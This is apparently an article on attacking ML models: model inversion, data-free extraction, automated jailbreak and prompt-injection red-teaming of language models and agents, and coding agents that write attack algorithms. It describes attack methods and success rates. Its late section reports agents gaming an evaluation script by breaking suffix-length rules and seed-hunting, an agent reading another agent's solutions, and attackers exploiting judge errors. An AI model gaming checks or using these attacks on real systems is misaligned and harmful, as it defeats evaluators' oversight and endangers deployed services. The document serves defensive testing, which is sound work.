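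*Plug & Play Attacks* (2022) uses publicly available pre-trained GANs, so the attacker does not have to train one for each target. The attack samples many latent codes, optimises the promising ones and selects the best final images. It also applies random transformations to the images, because an image that scores highly only before it is cropped or resized probably does not resemble the person.

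Both attacks use the target's gradients. An attacker who sees only scores could instead estimate the gradient with respect to the latent code, as TREMBA does. Other published attacks are designed to work from the target's outputs alone, including *Prediction Exposes Your Face* (2024) and *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Knowledge Transfer* (2023).

### Did the face come from the target or from the GAN?

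A GAN trained on faces produces a convincing face whatever the target has learned. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Variational Model Inversion Attacks*, interpret inversion in terms of probability, which helps to make this objection precise. By Bayes' rule,

$$\log p(z\mid c) = \log p(z) + \log f(c\mid G(z)) + \text{constant}$$

The first term on the right, the prior, comes from the GAN and its public data, and only the second comes from the target. If many different faces get nearly the same score for class $c$, the second term hardly distinguishes between them, so the details come from the GAN. Wang and colleagues look for a range of codes for each class instead of a single best one. A wide range of faces would warn the tester that the target's scores do not determine what the person looks like.

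One safeguard is to train the GAN on images of people who do not appear in the private data. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) does this when it reruns the Plug & Play attack on 100 classes, using a GAN trained on a face dataset that shares no identities with the two private datasets. This rules out the GAN having memorized the person, but the shape of the nose could still come from the GAN rather than the private data. As its title indicates, the paper finds a trade-off between privacy and resistance to adversarial examples, so an assessment should not assume that a robust model is private.

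A tester needs a separately trained recognition model, or people, to compare the result with real photographs of the person. The target's own confidence cannot establish whether the result resembles them, because the attack optimised the result to raise that confidence. As a control, the tester can also run the same attack on a model trained without that person and see how much less the result resembles them.

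### Ready-made generators

Ye, Zhu and colleagues used general-purpose generative models for extraction and inversion in *Data-Free Model-Related Attacks* (2025). Stable Diffusion XL generated the images and GPT-4 generated the text. The attacker has to know what the target's classes mean, but doesn't need training data or access to the target's weights.

1. The attacker asks the generator for examples of each class and discards any that the target puts in a different class.
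2. The attacker picks an example from each class and adds more and more random noise until the target's answer changes. The noisy versions from before that point join the dataset, because generated images alone are too clean and typical.
3. The attacker removes outliers. For each class, this means averaging the target's output vectors and dropping examples from other classes whose distance from that average is more than three standard deviations from the mean distance.

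The attacker then trains a copy on what remains. The table compares this copy's accuracy with that of two others. One had the target's architecture and was trained on the target's real training data, and the other was trained on random pixels or random words.

| Task | Target | Copy from generated data | Copy from real training data | Copy from random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 99.2% | 98.1% | 99.0% | 60.7% |
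| CIFAR-10 photographs | 88.7% | 82.6% | 85.3% | 38.3% |
| Skin cancer images | 92.3% | 90.1% | 90.7% | 82.3% |
| BBC news topics | 95.5% | 87.2% | 90.4% | 74.8% |
| IMDB film reviews | 86.7% | 80.6% | 85.5% | 62.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the copy trained on generated data reached 0.93 times the target's accuracy, about the same ratio as DFME reached with 20 million queries. Ye and colleagues generated at most 300 images per class for this task, plus the noisy versions. The targets differ, so the comparison is rough, but a ready-made generator seems to need far fewer queries than one trained from scratch. In a separate test, leaving out the noisy versions cut the copy's accuracy from 80.6% to 67.2%.

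The generator had learned from an enormous number of photographs, so "data-free" means only that the attacker collects none. To check that the method works on unseen data, Ye and colleagues built a new dataset from videos of cats, dogs and birds, and the copy reached 86.1% accuracy. But the generator had already learned from pictures of these animals, even if these exact pictures were new to it. A fairer test would use a subject that few public images show, such as faults in one company's products.

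The inversion results call for more caution. When the target returns only labels, the method uses a generated example of the class as its reconstruction. The generator produces the entire image, and the target only confirms its label. Ye and colleagues argue that such examples could still expose people with a rare disease, but the generator could produce the same image from the disease's name, without access to the target.

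When the target returns scores, the attacker trains a network to reconstruct inputs from their score vectors, then uses it to recover an input that someone else submitted. On CIFAR-10, the target put 60.8% of the reconstructions in the right class, compared with 67.1% for a version trained on the real data. Ten scores hold too little information to specify a photograph, so most of the detail must again come from the training images.

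The text examples are harder to believe. The film-review classifier has two classes, so its output amounts to a single probability. That can't plausibly carry enough information to recover a review's wording, yet the printed reconstruction repeats most of the words of a particular review. The paper states that the original texts were not used in training and does not explain where the words came from. A tester should reproduce this result before relying on it.

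Ye and colleagues also tested membership inference, which is used to determine whether a given record was in the training data. Their attack scored between 0.52 and 0.56, where guessing scores 0.5, so it revealed very little in this form.

### Rate limits, labels and monitoring

A limit on calls affects extraction far more than evasion. With a cap of 10,000 calls a day, DFME's 20 million queries would take almost five and a half years from one account, though an attacker with 100 accounts could finish in 20 days. The same cap would let an attacker run Square Attack on more than 100 images a day, given its average query count on ResNet-50. It would also do little to slow an attack that needs only a few thousand generated images.

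If a model returns only labels, DFME cannot recover logits, and TREMBA and Square Attack have no score to improve. This restriction does not stop a TREMBA image that works on the first attempt, attacks such as DFMS-HL, or label-only evasion attacks. Ye and colleagues say their extraction also works with labels alone, although their filtering step depends on scores.

Some services return gradients as well as scores to explain their predictions, and *MEGEX* (2021) describes how to extract a model from such a service. The attacker receives the gradients that DFME has to estimate, so a tester should count an explanation feature as extra access to the model.

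Monitoring works best against attacks whose queries look alike or unusual. NES and Square Attack send many slightly different versions of the same image, which an operator can spot by comparing recent queries from one account. DFME's objective does not reward realistic images, so its queries may stand out from normal traffic. Images from Stable Diffusion are harder to pick out. Ye and colleagues used GPT-4o to identify the synthetic data and detected about half of it, but an attacker can replace the detected images by generating more.

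Ye and colleagues also added random noise to the target's scores, which cut the CIFAR-10 copy's accuracy from 81.6% to 74.5% but barely affected inversion. The noise had a standard deviation of about 0.32, on scores that run from 0 to 1. If the top two labels were 0.3 apart, this noise would swap them about a quarter of the time, so honest users would also get many wrong answers.

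## Language models that write test prompts for other language models

An attacker can improve an image query through many small changes to its pixels or latent code, but a prompt cannot be changed by such small amounts because it is a sequence of tokens from a fixed list. Replacing even one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. An attacker with the target's weights can compute a gradient for the numbers that represent each token inside the model, but a step along that gradient usually leads to numbers that match no token. Trying every combination is also impossible, because a list of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ different prompts of 20 tokens.

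A language model avoids part of this problem because it already produces fluent text. The attacker can compare whole prompts instead of single tokens. Each prompt resembles something a user might type, whereas gradient-based searches over text often produce strings that look like nonsense.

A chatbot that answers one prompt safely may still fail several turns later, so the attacker has to choose each message based on the target's earlier replies.

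### Generated questions and a classifier

This line of work began with Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. Red teaming means testing a system by simulating an attack on it, and human testers had until then written most of the test prompts. Perez and colleagues automated the work in three stages:

1. A language model generates test questions.
2. The target answers each one.
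3. A classifier picks out the harmful answers.

None of these stages needs gradients. The classifier can even be a simple program, such as one that looks for social security numbers.

Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, wrote the test questions for a chatbot that was also built on Gopher. Given only a one-line instruction, it produced 500,000 questions, and the classifier labelled 3.7% of the chatbot's replies offensive. In addition, 1,709 of the replies repeated at least 13 consecutive words from the training data. Changing the instruction changed what the questions tested for. When Gopher had to write questions about phone numbers, 3,206 of 100,000 replies contained a phone number.

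Perez and colleagues also ran conversations between the two models, with up to eight turns each. In the adversarial conversations, the share of offensive replies tended to rise as the conversation went on, and a chatbot that had already given offensive replies was more likely to give another. A test made up of single questions would not have shown either pattern.

### What the attacker, target and judge receive

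In the simplest version of that method, the generator never sees the target's replies. Later attacks feed the replies back to the generator. For example, a tester might put a dummy password in a chatbot's instructions and check whether a user can get the chatbot to reveal it. The generator writes a prompt and the chatbot refuses, so a judge scores the attempt 1 out of 10. The generator reads the refusal and the score, then writes another prompt. The loop ends when the chatbot reveals the password or the attempts run out.

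| Role | What it receives | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | The test goal and, after the first round, its earlier prompts, the target's replies and the judge's feedback | The next prompt |
| Target | The prompt, its usual instructions and any earlier turns of the conversation | A reply |
| Judge | The test goal and the target's reply | A score, sometimes with comments |

The judge needs the test goal because the attacker may drift towards an easier request, and a helpful answer to a harmless question is not a successful attack.

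Some experiments use a second judge outside the loop. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) used one judge to guide the attacker and a separate classifier to score every reply afterwards. They also ran one attack with different judges in the loop. Better judges picked out the most promising prompt more reliably, which raised the success rate when only that prompt counted, but the choice of judge made almost no difference when all 25 attempts counted. A tester who scores every reply afterwards can therefore use a less expensive judge in the loop.

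### Refining and searching without training

The simplest design gives an unmodified language model a description of the task and lets it revise its prompts. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) describes PAIR, which uses this design and runs several conversations in parallel. In one comparison, it used 30 conversations of three rounds each, or at most 90 prompts per test goal. Using many short conversations reduces the risk of using all the prompts on one bad idea. On a benchmark of 100 test goals, finding a successful prompt took 34 seconds on average and cost about three US cents.

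A search keeps several candidate prompts and chooses which ones to develop. In a tree search such as TAP, the attacker model writes several variants of each surviving prompt, and only the best go on to the next round. With five survivors and three variants of each, a round produces 15 prompts, of which the search keeps five. An evolutionary search also combines parts of different prompts. In their red-teaming survey *Against The Achilles' Heel*, Lin, Mu and colleagues (2025) describe all such methods by three choices: which prompts the search can reach, what it maximises, and how it gets from one prompt to the next. They note that automated searches scale well but often lack diversity.

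Panfilov and colleagues gave four attacks the same query budget. PAIR and TAP did better overall than PAP, which also works in a single turn, and Crescendo, which spreads its attempt over several turns. But PAP and Crescendo had higher success rates on the more robust targets, so a tester who ran only the attack with the best average could miss weaknesses in a well-defended model.

Using the target's replies to revise prompts matters more as targets improve. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tested four families of attack on 7,826 harmful requests and counted a success only when at least two of three judge models agreed. Both targets resisted most attacks. Fixed methods of disguising a request almost never worked, and most successes came from attacks that revised their prompts after each reply.

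### Training the attacker

Prompting and searching start over for each test goal. Reinforcement learning instead adjusts the attacking model's weights to make rewarded outputs more likely. This produces an amortised attack, like a trained perturbation generator, because most of the computation is done once, during training. The reward comes from the judge, so the attacker still needs no gradients from the target.

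Many recent attackers train with group-relative policy optimization (GRPO). The attacker writes a group of prompts for one test goal, and each prompt $i$ receives a reward $r_i$ of 1 for success or 0 for failure. Training then uses the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r+\eta}$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward, $\sigma_r$ is its standard deviation and $\eta$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If four prompts out of 16 succeed, each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The update makes the successful prompts more likely and the others less likely. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing.

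### Why success alone makes the attacker repeat itself

Suppose an attacker knows two kinds of prompt. Kind A succeeds 60% of the time and kind B 50%. If it uses A for a share $p$ of its attempts, its expected reward is

$$0.6p + 0.5(1-p) = 0.5 + 0.1p$$

which is highest at $p=1$. Training pushes the attacker to drop B, even though B works half the time and may expose a different weakness.

In Perez and colleagues' first experiments, the most heavily optimised attacker drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". To limit such repetition, they had penalised the attacker for moving away from the original language model. A stronger penalty preserves diversity but makes the attack less effective.

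Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, rewarded novelty directly. Their attacker maximises the average of

$$R(y) - \beta\,D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \lambda_E\log\pi(x\mid z) + \sum_i\lambda_i B_i(x)$$

Here $\pi$ is the attacker, $z$ is its instruction, $x$ is the prompt it writes, and $y$ is the target's reply.

- $R(y)$ is the judge's score.
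- The second term is the penalty for moving away from the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.
- The third rewards randomness, because an unlikely prompt has a very negative logarithm.
- Each $B_i$ is a novelty reward, which falls as the prompt becomes more similar to earlier ones. One version counts shared word sequences. The other compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning.

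An attacker can choose at random among a few old prompts, so randomness alone does not ensure new ones. Suppose the example above includes a novelty reward, under which the total reward for each kind of prompt falls by 0.4 times its share of the attempts. If A's share is $p$, the reward is $0.6-0.4p$ for A and $0.5-0.4(1-p)$ for B. These are equal at $p=0.625$, so the attacker keeps using B for 37.5% of its attempts.

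Hong and colleagues used a small GPT-2 model to attack targets that included GPT-2 and the seven-billion-parameter Dolly, and a toxicity classifier to score the responses. The novelty rewards made the prompts much more varied. The number of successful prompts did not fall on GPT-2, and it rose on the instruction-following models.

Another approach is to choose the range of goals before generating attacks. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a language model writes many different goals, each with its own criterion for success. The attacker model then makes several attempts at each goal and receives a higher reward for attempts that differ from its earlier ones.

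### How much the attack narrows

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured how much diversity an attacker's prompts lost in each of three training runs. Diversity was the average distance between the embeddings of prompts written for the same test goal. The attacker was Qwen2.5-14B, the target was Phi-4-mini, and the judge was the classifier from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. During each run, the target was also trained to refuse the prompts that had worked. After 24 updates, the prompts had 61% to 63% of their original diversity, and the attackers' success rate on the first attempt had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points.

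*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) compared three versions of the training to find the cause. In each round, the attacker wrote 16 prompts for each of 96 goals. The last column of the table covers the training prompts from the final four rounds, and the rest of the table gives results on 26 other goals.

| Version | Diversity kept after 12 updates | After 24 updates | Success on first attempt after 24 | Prompts with the most common opening |
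|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target also trains | 89% | 55% | 96% | 83–88% |
| Target stays fixed | 50% | 52% | 77% | 80–92% |
| Target trains, attacker learns at half speed | 99.5% | 71% | 50% | 62–77% |

The version with a fixed target is the closest to an ordinary assessment, where the model under test does not change, and its range of prompts narrowed soonest. By the end, each attacker could succeed on all 26 goals within eight attempts. A report that gave only this 100% success rate would leave out that most of the prompts began with the same four words.

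In the last six rounds against the fixed target, prompts with the common opening succeeded 60% of the time, and prompts with other openings still succeeded 47% of the time. The attacker had mostly abandoned prompts that were nearly as good, which is what we would expect from the example with A and B. Each version ran only once, so the exact timing is uncertain. Longer prompts also account for some of the measured loss of diversity.

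The share of three-word sequences that the prompts had in common barely changed during training, so a novelty reward based on shared wording would have had almost no effect. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) reports a similar result. Its attacker also narrowed to a few approaches, and a method for keeping its token choices varied did not change the dominant approach. The paper proposes rewarding new strategies instead of new wording. For an assessment, this means grouping successful prompts by strategy and reporting the number of groups alongside the success rate.

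### The capability gap

A test's result also depends on how capable the attacker model is. Panfilov and colleagues tested more than 600 pairs of attackers and targets on 50 HarmBench requests, with up to 25 attempts per request. For each pair, they kept the best result from their four attacks. They measured a model's capability by its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning.

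Stronger models were better attackers and, in most cases, harder targets. Success depended mainly on the gap between the two, which the paper defines as

$$\delta = \ln\frac{a}{1-a} - \ln\frac{t}{1-t}$$

where $a$ is the attacker's score and $t$ is the target's. The predicted success rate is $1/(1+e^{-(k\delta+b)})$, and the typical values across targets were $k=1.73$ and $b=-0.79$. The table applies this formula to an attacker that scores 0.62, about the level of the strongest attacker in the study.

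| Target's score | Gap | Predicted success within 25 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.90 | 68% |
| 0.62 | 0 | 31% |
| 0.80 | −0.90 | 9% |

The same target could therefore look safe or unsafe depending on which attacker model the tester chose. Testers should name the attacker model in their findings, and the release of a stronger one is a reason to repeat the test.

Four early Llama models resisted attack much better than the curve would predict from their scores, perhaps because of unusually heavy safety training. The prediction that human testers will become less effective as models improve is uncertain, because it relies on an assumed test score for the human and extends the curve to models that did not yet exist.

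Panfilov and colleagues used general-purpose models that had no training in attacking other models. They acknowledge that such training might make a weak model a much stronger attacker without raising its test score. Later work on agents confirmed this.

### Text planted in documents and web pages

To test an agent with indirect prompt injection, the tester gives the attacker model the user's task and a second task that the agent should not perform. The attacker model writes a passage, which the tester inserts into a document, email or web page that the agent will read in a test environment. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out the second task. Success is often easier to judge than whether a reply is harmful, because the agent's record of actions shows what it did, such as sending a dummy file to a test address.

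Hand-written injections are a weak test. In *Learning to Inject* (2026), two standard templates succeeded on 3.16% and 6.22% of cases against GPT-4o-mini, and an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning did substantially better. Refining an injection after each failure also helps. *IterInject* (2026) used this method on 248 cases for each of four agent models.

| Target model | Cases broken | Average attempt at first success |
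|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 96% | 1.62 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 65% | 2.96 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 60% | 3.07 |
| GLM-5.1 | 35% | 6.21 |

The more robust models took more attempts to break, so a test that stopped after two or three would underestimate their weaknesses the most.

Training an attacker against a very robust target has a starting problem. If $s$ is the chance that one injection succeeds, a group of $K$ attempts contains both successes and failures with probability

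$$1-(1-s)^K-s^K$$

With 16 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 81% when $s$ is 0.1 but only 1.6% when $s$ is 0.001. When no attempt succeeds, training makes no progress. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem with two recent OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra. Their attacker, a small model with four billion parameters, still had a 0% success rate against both after training with existing methods.

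They trained it on easier targets first and moved it to a harder target only when it already succeeded there occasionally. The table gives its success rates on AgentDyn, a benchmark of 560 injection cases.

| Target | One attempt | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 69.6% | 93.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 18.3% | 45.0% |

The order of targets strongly affected the results. Starting with a different weak model gave a 1.4% success rate within ten attempts on GPT-5.6-Luna, compared with 87.5% for the better choice at the same stage. A failed training run may therefore be due to a bad starting point rather than a safe target.

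The overall figures include the part of the benchmark the attacker had trained on. On the other two parts, it broke GPT-5.6-Terra in 45.0% and 31.7% of cases within ten attempts, so its skill carried over to new tasks. It also carried over to new models. Without further training, the attacker broke GPT-6-Luna in 47.3% of cases within ten attempts. Some human attacks also carry over between models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 participants made more than 271,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded between 0.5% and 8.5% of the time, depending on the model. Injections that worked on the most robust models often worked on others, but those that worked on weak models rarely worked on stronger ones.

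### Attackers with inside access

A developer can give its attacker model more information than an outsider would have. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker trained to test a browser agent. The attacker sends a draft injection to a simulator, which returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. It uses this record to revise the injection, and can repeat the process several times before choosing a final version. Some of its attacks led the agent to carry out harmful tasks that took tens or even hundreds of steps. Outside users cannot see the agent's reasoning, so this kind of test assumes more than black-box access, and testers should state this when they report results.

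OpenAI later trained a stronger attacker, GPT-Red, by self-play, in which attackers and targets learn at the same time. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the attacker earns a reward for causing a failure, and the targets earn one for resisting and completing the user's task, so a target can't win by refusing to do anything. GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of a set of injection scenarios it had not trained on, compared with 13% for human testers. The announcement does not give the number of attempts on each side, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

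OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, but it had been trained to resist that attacker. Although Yin and colleagues tested other GPT-5.6 models with a different kind of injection, their results are a reason not to treat 0.05% as a general measure of safety.

Self-play might also keep the attacks varied, because a prompt that stops working earns no reward. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, 2026), the paper on the same system, describes a diverse group of targets and reports that the attacker also works on models and environments it did not train on. A changing target may not be enough on its own, since in Tava's results, training a single target alongside the attacker delayed the narrowing by several rounds but did not prevent it.

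### When the attacker refuses

Most commercial language models have safety training, and many will refuse to write an attack. A careless test can count these refusals as attacks that the target resisted. Suppose an attacker model refuses 40 of 100 requests, and 12 of the 60 prompts it writes succeed. The attack success rate is 12% of the requests but 20% of the prompts the target received. A platform should record the attacker's refusals separately and report both success rates.

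Panfilov and colleagues trained their attacker models further to stop them from refusing, so that refusals would not distort the comparison of their ability. Earlier studies had mostly chosen attackers with little safety training, which restricted them to weaker models and probably lowered their success rates, given the capability gap between attacker and target. An attacker that doesn't refuse is dangerous if it leaks. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases, and Tava kept the trained attackers and their prompts private.

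### When the attacker learns to satisfy the judge

An attacker model is trained to maximise the judge's score, which is only an estimate of harm. If the judge wrongly flags some kind of harmless reply, prompts that produce such replies earn a reward, and training makes them more common. A judge that is accurate on ordinary conversations can therefore make errors much more often on the output of an attacker trained against it.

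The form of the reward can make this worse. Perez and colleagues used $-\ln(1-r)$, where $r$ is the classifier's estimated probability that the reply is offensive. A reply rated 0.90 gets a reward of 2.3, and one rated 0.99 gets twice that, 4.6, although it may be no more harmful. Training therefore favours whatever makes the classifier most certain. Perez and colleagues recommend using an unreliable classifier only to suggest possible failures for people or other classifiers to check.

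In Tava's experiments, the HarmBench classifier both rewarded the attacker and measured its success, without a human audit, so some of the measured gain could come from errors that the attacker had learned to trigger. A second judge that was not used in training reduces this risk, as long as it does not make the same mistakes. A tester can also compare how often the two judges agree at the start and end of training. If agreement falls as the reward rises, the attacker has probably begun to exploit the first judge.

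## Coding agents that write the attack program

A language model that writes test prompts usually works within a method that people designed, such as a tree search. A coding agent can instead write the method as a program, then test and revise it. The program may be an ordinary gradient-based attack.

Researchers began automating this work before language models could do it. In *Automated Decision-based Adversarial Attacks* (2021), a random search assembled attack programs from basic mathematical operations and tested them on a small, fast model. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) describes a tool that searches for the strongest combination of known techniques against a given defence. Both methods could find only attacks built from the components they were given, whereas a coding agent can write arbitrary code.

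### AutoAdvExBench: breaking published defences

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could break 75 defended image classifiers. Of these, 51 use code from research projects, and 24 come from a self-study course that rewrote known defences to make them easy to analyse. The agent receives the defence's code and 1,000 images, which it must alter within a fixed perturbation budget. It breaks the defence if the classifier's accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

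The agent worked in four steps. The numbers show how many of the 51 research defences Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through each one.

1. Run the defended classifier on an image (31).
2. Make the whole computation differentiable, so that gradients can pass through it (22).
3. Attack with FGSM (13).
4. Extend this to PGD (11).

Most failures therefore came before the agent tried any attack. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. When a defence distorted the gradients so that PGD failed, the agent never found a fix.

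The first two rows of the table are from March 2025, and the last two are from the version that Carlini and colleagues published that July.

| Agent | Research defences broken | Course defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Several agents combined | 37% | 87% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 did about equally well on the course defences, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many research defences. A test on only the tidy code of the course defences would not have shown this difference. Both models are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current agents can do.

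### How Claudini works

In AutoAdvExBench, the agent has to break a particular defence. *Claudini* (Panfilov, Romov and colleagues, March 2026, later revised) gave agents the more general task of designing a better attack algorithm.

The algorithms search for a suffix, a short sequence of tokens that makes a language model produce a chosen output when it is added to the input. If the chosen output consists of the tokens $t_1,\ldots,t_T$, the loss for a suffix $x$ is

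$$L(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log p(t_i\mid \text{input with } x,\ t_1,\ldots,t_{i-1})$$

Suppose the chosen output has two tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8. The loss is 0.92. A suffix that raises both probabilities to 0.9 cuts the loss to 0.21.

GCG, a well-known attack of this kind, uses the gradient only to shortlist token replacements, because gradient steps rarely land on real tokens. It then tests the replacements on the model and keeps the one with the lowest loss.

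The agent starts with a library of 33 published methods, some of which use no gradients, and repeats a loop:

1. It reads the code and results of earlier methods.
2. It writes a new method.
3. An evaluation script runs the method on a few training examples, with a fixed suffix length and a fixed limit on computation.
4. The agent reads the resulting loss, records what it tried and starts again.

Without the limit on computation, the agent could lower the loss just by making the attack run longer. At the end, the researchers test the methods on examples the agent never saw and, in some experiments, on new models.

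Building such a library takes a lot of work, but software can also automate part of it. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) describes a system that turns papers about attacks into runnable code. The strongest attacks the system reproduced had success rates above 90% on up to eight of ten models.

### Results against two defended models

One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that filters messages by labelling them as safe or unsafe. The attack succeeds if the filter labels a harmful query as safe. The latest version of *Claudini* reports a success rate of up to 80%, compared with less than 50% for existing methods. A successful attack only gets the query past the filter, and the model that receives the query may still refuse to answer.

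The other target was Meta-SecAlign-70B, which its developers trained to ignore instructions planted in documents. The agents never worked on this model, but developed their methods on smaller models, where the task was to force an output of ten random tokens. Random tokens have no meaning to exploit, so a method has to be good at optimisation in general. The best methods then made Meta-SecAlign-70B print a chosen word in all 50 test cases. The best prior automated method had a success rate of 82%, after the researchers had tuned its settings.

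The algorithm transferred to the new model, Meta-SecAlign, but the attack still had to compute a new suffix for each test case using that model's gradients.

Earlier versions gave lower figures. An earlier abstract of *Claudini* reports 40% on the safeguard model, compared with at most 10% for existing methods, and 100% on Meta-SecAlign, compared with 56%. The figures for existing methods also rose, so better agents can't explain the whole change. Citations of these results should state the version.

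The 100% may also overstate the risk from an outside attacker. The attack fed tokens directly to the model, and some suffixes may turn into different tokens when an attacker submits them as text.

### How much came from tuning

Every attack has settings, such as the step size and the number of restarts. Panfilov and colleagues tested whether the agent did more than choose better settings by also tuning 25 published methods with Optuna, a program that uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next settings. Optuna had 100 trials per method, or 2,500 in total, while the agent had 100 experiments. The sixth version of the agent's attack already had a lower training loss than any of the tuned methods.

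The table shows the lowest loss that any method in each group reached on new random outputs.

| Model under attack | Published, default settings | Published, tuned | Written by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4.04 | 2.24 | 0.27 |
| Llama-2-7B | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.97 |
| Gemma-7B | 2.93 | 2.44 | 2.33 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.27 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.15 | 2.01 | 0.40 |

The agent's methods did best on three of the five models. On Llama-2-7B, even the published methods with default settings did better than the agent's, although the agent had spent 44 of its 100 experiments on that model. Optuna tuned the methods only on Qwen-2.5-7B, so tuning might have helped more on the other models if it had included them.

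The best single method had an average loss across the five models of 3.23 with default settings, 2.51 after tuning, and 1.85 when the agent wrote the method. Ordinary tuning therefore achieved about half the improvement. Panfilov and colleagues conclude that anyone who proposes a new attack should compare it with tuned versions of older ones.

Panfilov and colleagues found no fundamentally new algorithm among the agents' methods. The agents mostly merged parts of published methods and then tuned the result, and most versions were tuned variants. Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 separately combined the same two published methods, with different settings. Most of the new ideas were ways to restart a stalled search. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that the set-up may have discouraged originality, because the agents had to run a full attack to test each idea, whereas a human researcher would also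 test smaller pieces.

### A minimum bar for new defences

Panfilov and colleagues propose that any new defence should have to withstand an attack search run by an agent. They argue that a defence that fails this test cannot credibly be called robust.

Weak testing has often made defences look better than they are. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), researchers tuned and scaled up general attack methods against 12 recent defences, and the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. An agent could do much of this tuning for a developer without a team of attack specialists.

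Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, applied the Claudini loop to their own defence, which controls how much a model attends to untrusted text. Five of the nine authors had also worked on Claudini, so this was not an independent trial of the method. The agent, GPT-5.6-Sol, produced 50 versions of an attack, and the researchers chose one to test on new cases. The table gives success rates on 100 cases of indirect prompt injection against GPT-OSS-20B without a defence, with SecAlign (the training method behind Meta-SecAlign) and with Heads of Security.

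| Attack | No defence | SecAlign | Heads of Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed injections | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Attacker models trained by reinforcement learning, best result | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| Gradient-based attack written by the agent | 95% | 100% | 90% |

A tester who used only the fixed injections would have found all three versions equally safe. The trained attackers had black-box access and the agent's attack had white-box access, so the last two rows describe different threats. Against Heads of Security, the white-box attack needed about $3\times10^{16}$ arithmetic operations to succeed in half of the cases, compared with less than $10^{16}$ against the other two versions. A developer learns more from this difference than from the success rate at the full budget, where all three versions look badly broken.

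The proposed test is better at exposing weak defences than at confirming strong ones, because a different agent or a longer search might still break a defence that passes.

### Agents that exploit the evaluation script

An agent may learn to lower the script's loss without improving the attack. In one run against the safeguard model, the agent trained on a single query. After about 95 versions, it ran out of real improvements and began to break the rules. It used longer suffixes than the test allowed, searched for lucky random seeds, and started each run from the best suffix of the previous one. These tricks cut the training loss from 1.188 to 0.028 but did not help on new queries. About half of the run's 189 versions came from this phase.

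Testing on new examples does not catch every shortcut. The suffix was long enough to contain the random output it was supposed to force, so GPT-5.5 put that output into the starting suffix. This was within the rules and worked on any random output. The resulting method had a loss of 0.04 on new examples, the lowest of any agent's, but on Meta-SecAlign it did worse than the best tuned published method. A tester should therefore try the finished attack on a different task as well as on new examples.

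In another run, an agent found a second agent using the same graphics cards, read that agent's solutions and tried to build on them. The researchers stopped the run and restarted it from an earlier point. A platform would need to isolate its agents to prevent this.

Shilov and colleagues did not let the agent change the test cases, random seed, suffix length, compute budget or success criterion. They judged each version mainly by whether the target carried out the injected action, and used the loss only to compare versions that never succeeded. These rules block the tricks from the safeguard run, but an agent could still overfit because there are only six development cases.

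### What a search costs

The GPT-5.5 run on random outputs used 260 million tokens and took about 19 minutes per experiment, so 100 experiments take about 32 hours, or about 160 card-hours on five graphics cards. At an assumed $2 per card-hour, the computing would cost about $320. The agents ran on ordinary subscriptions costing between $20 and $200.

Running the finished attack can take nearly as much computation as finding it. Unlike a trained generator, these attacks start a new optimisation for each input. On Meta-SecAlign-70B, each test case had a budget of $10^{18}$ operations. A card that performs an assumed $10^{14}$ operations per second would need 2.8 hours per case, or 139 hours for all 50. A company could afford this for a major release, but repeating it after every small update would be expensive.

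### Testing without the target's weights

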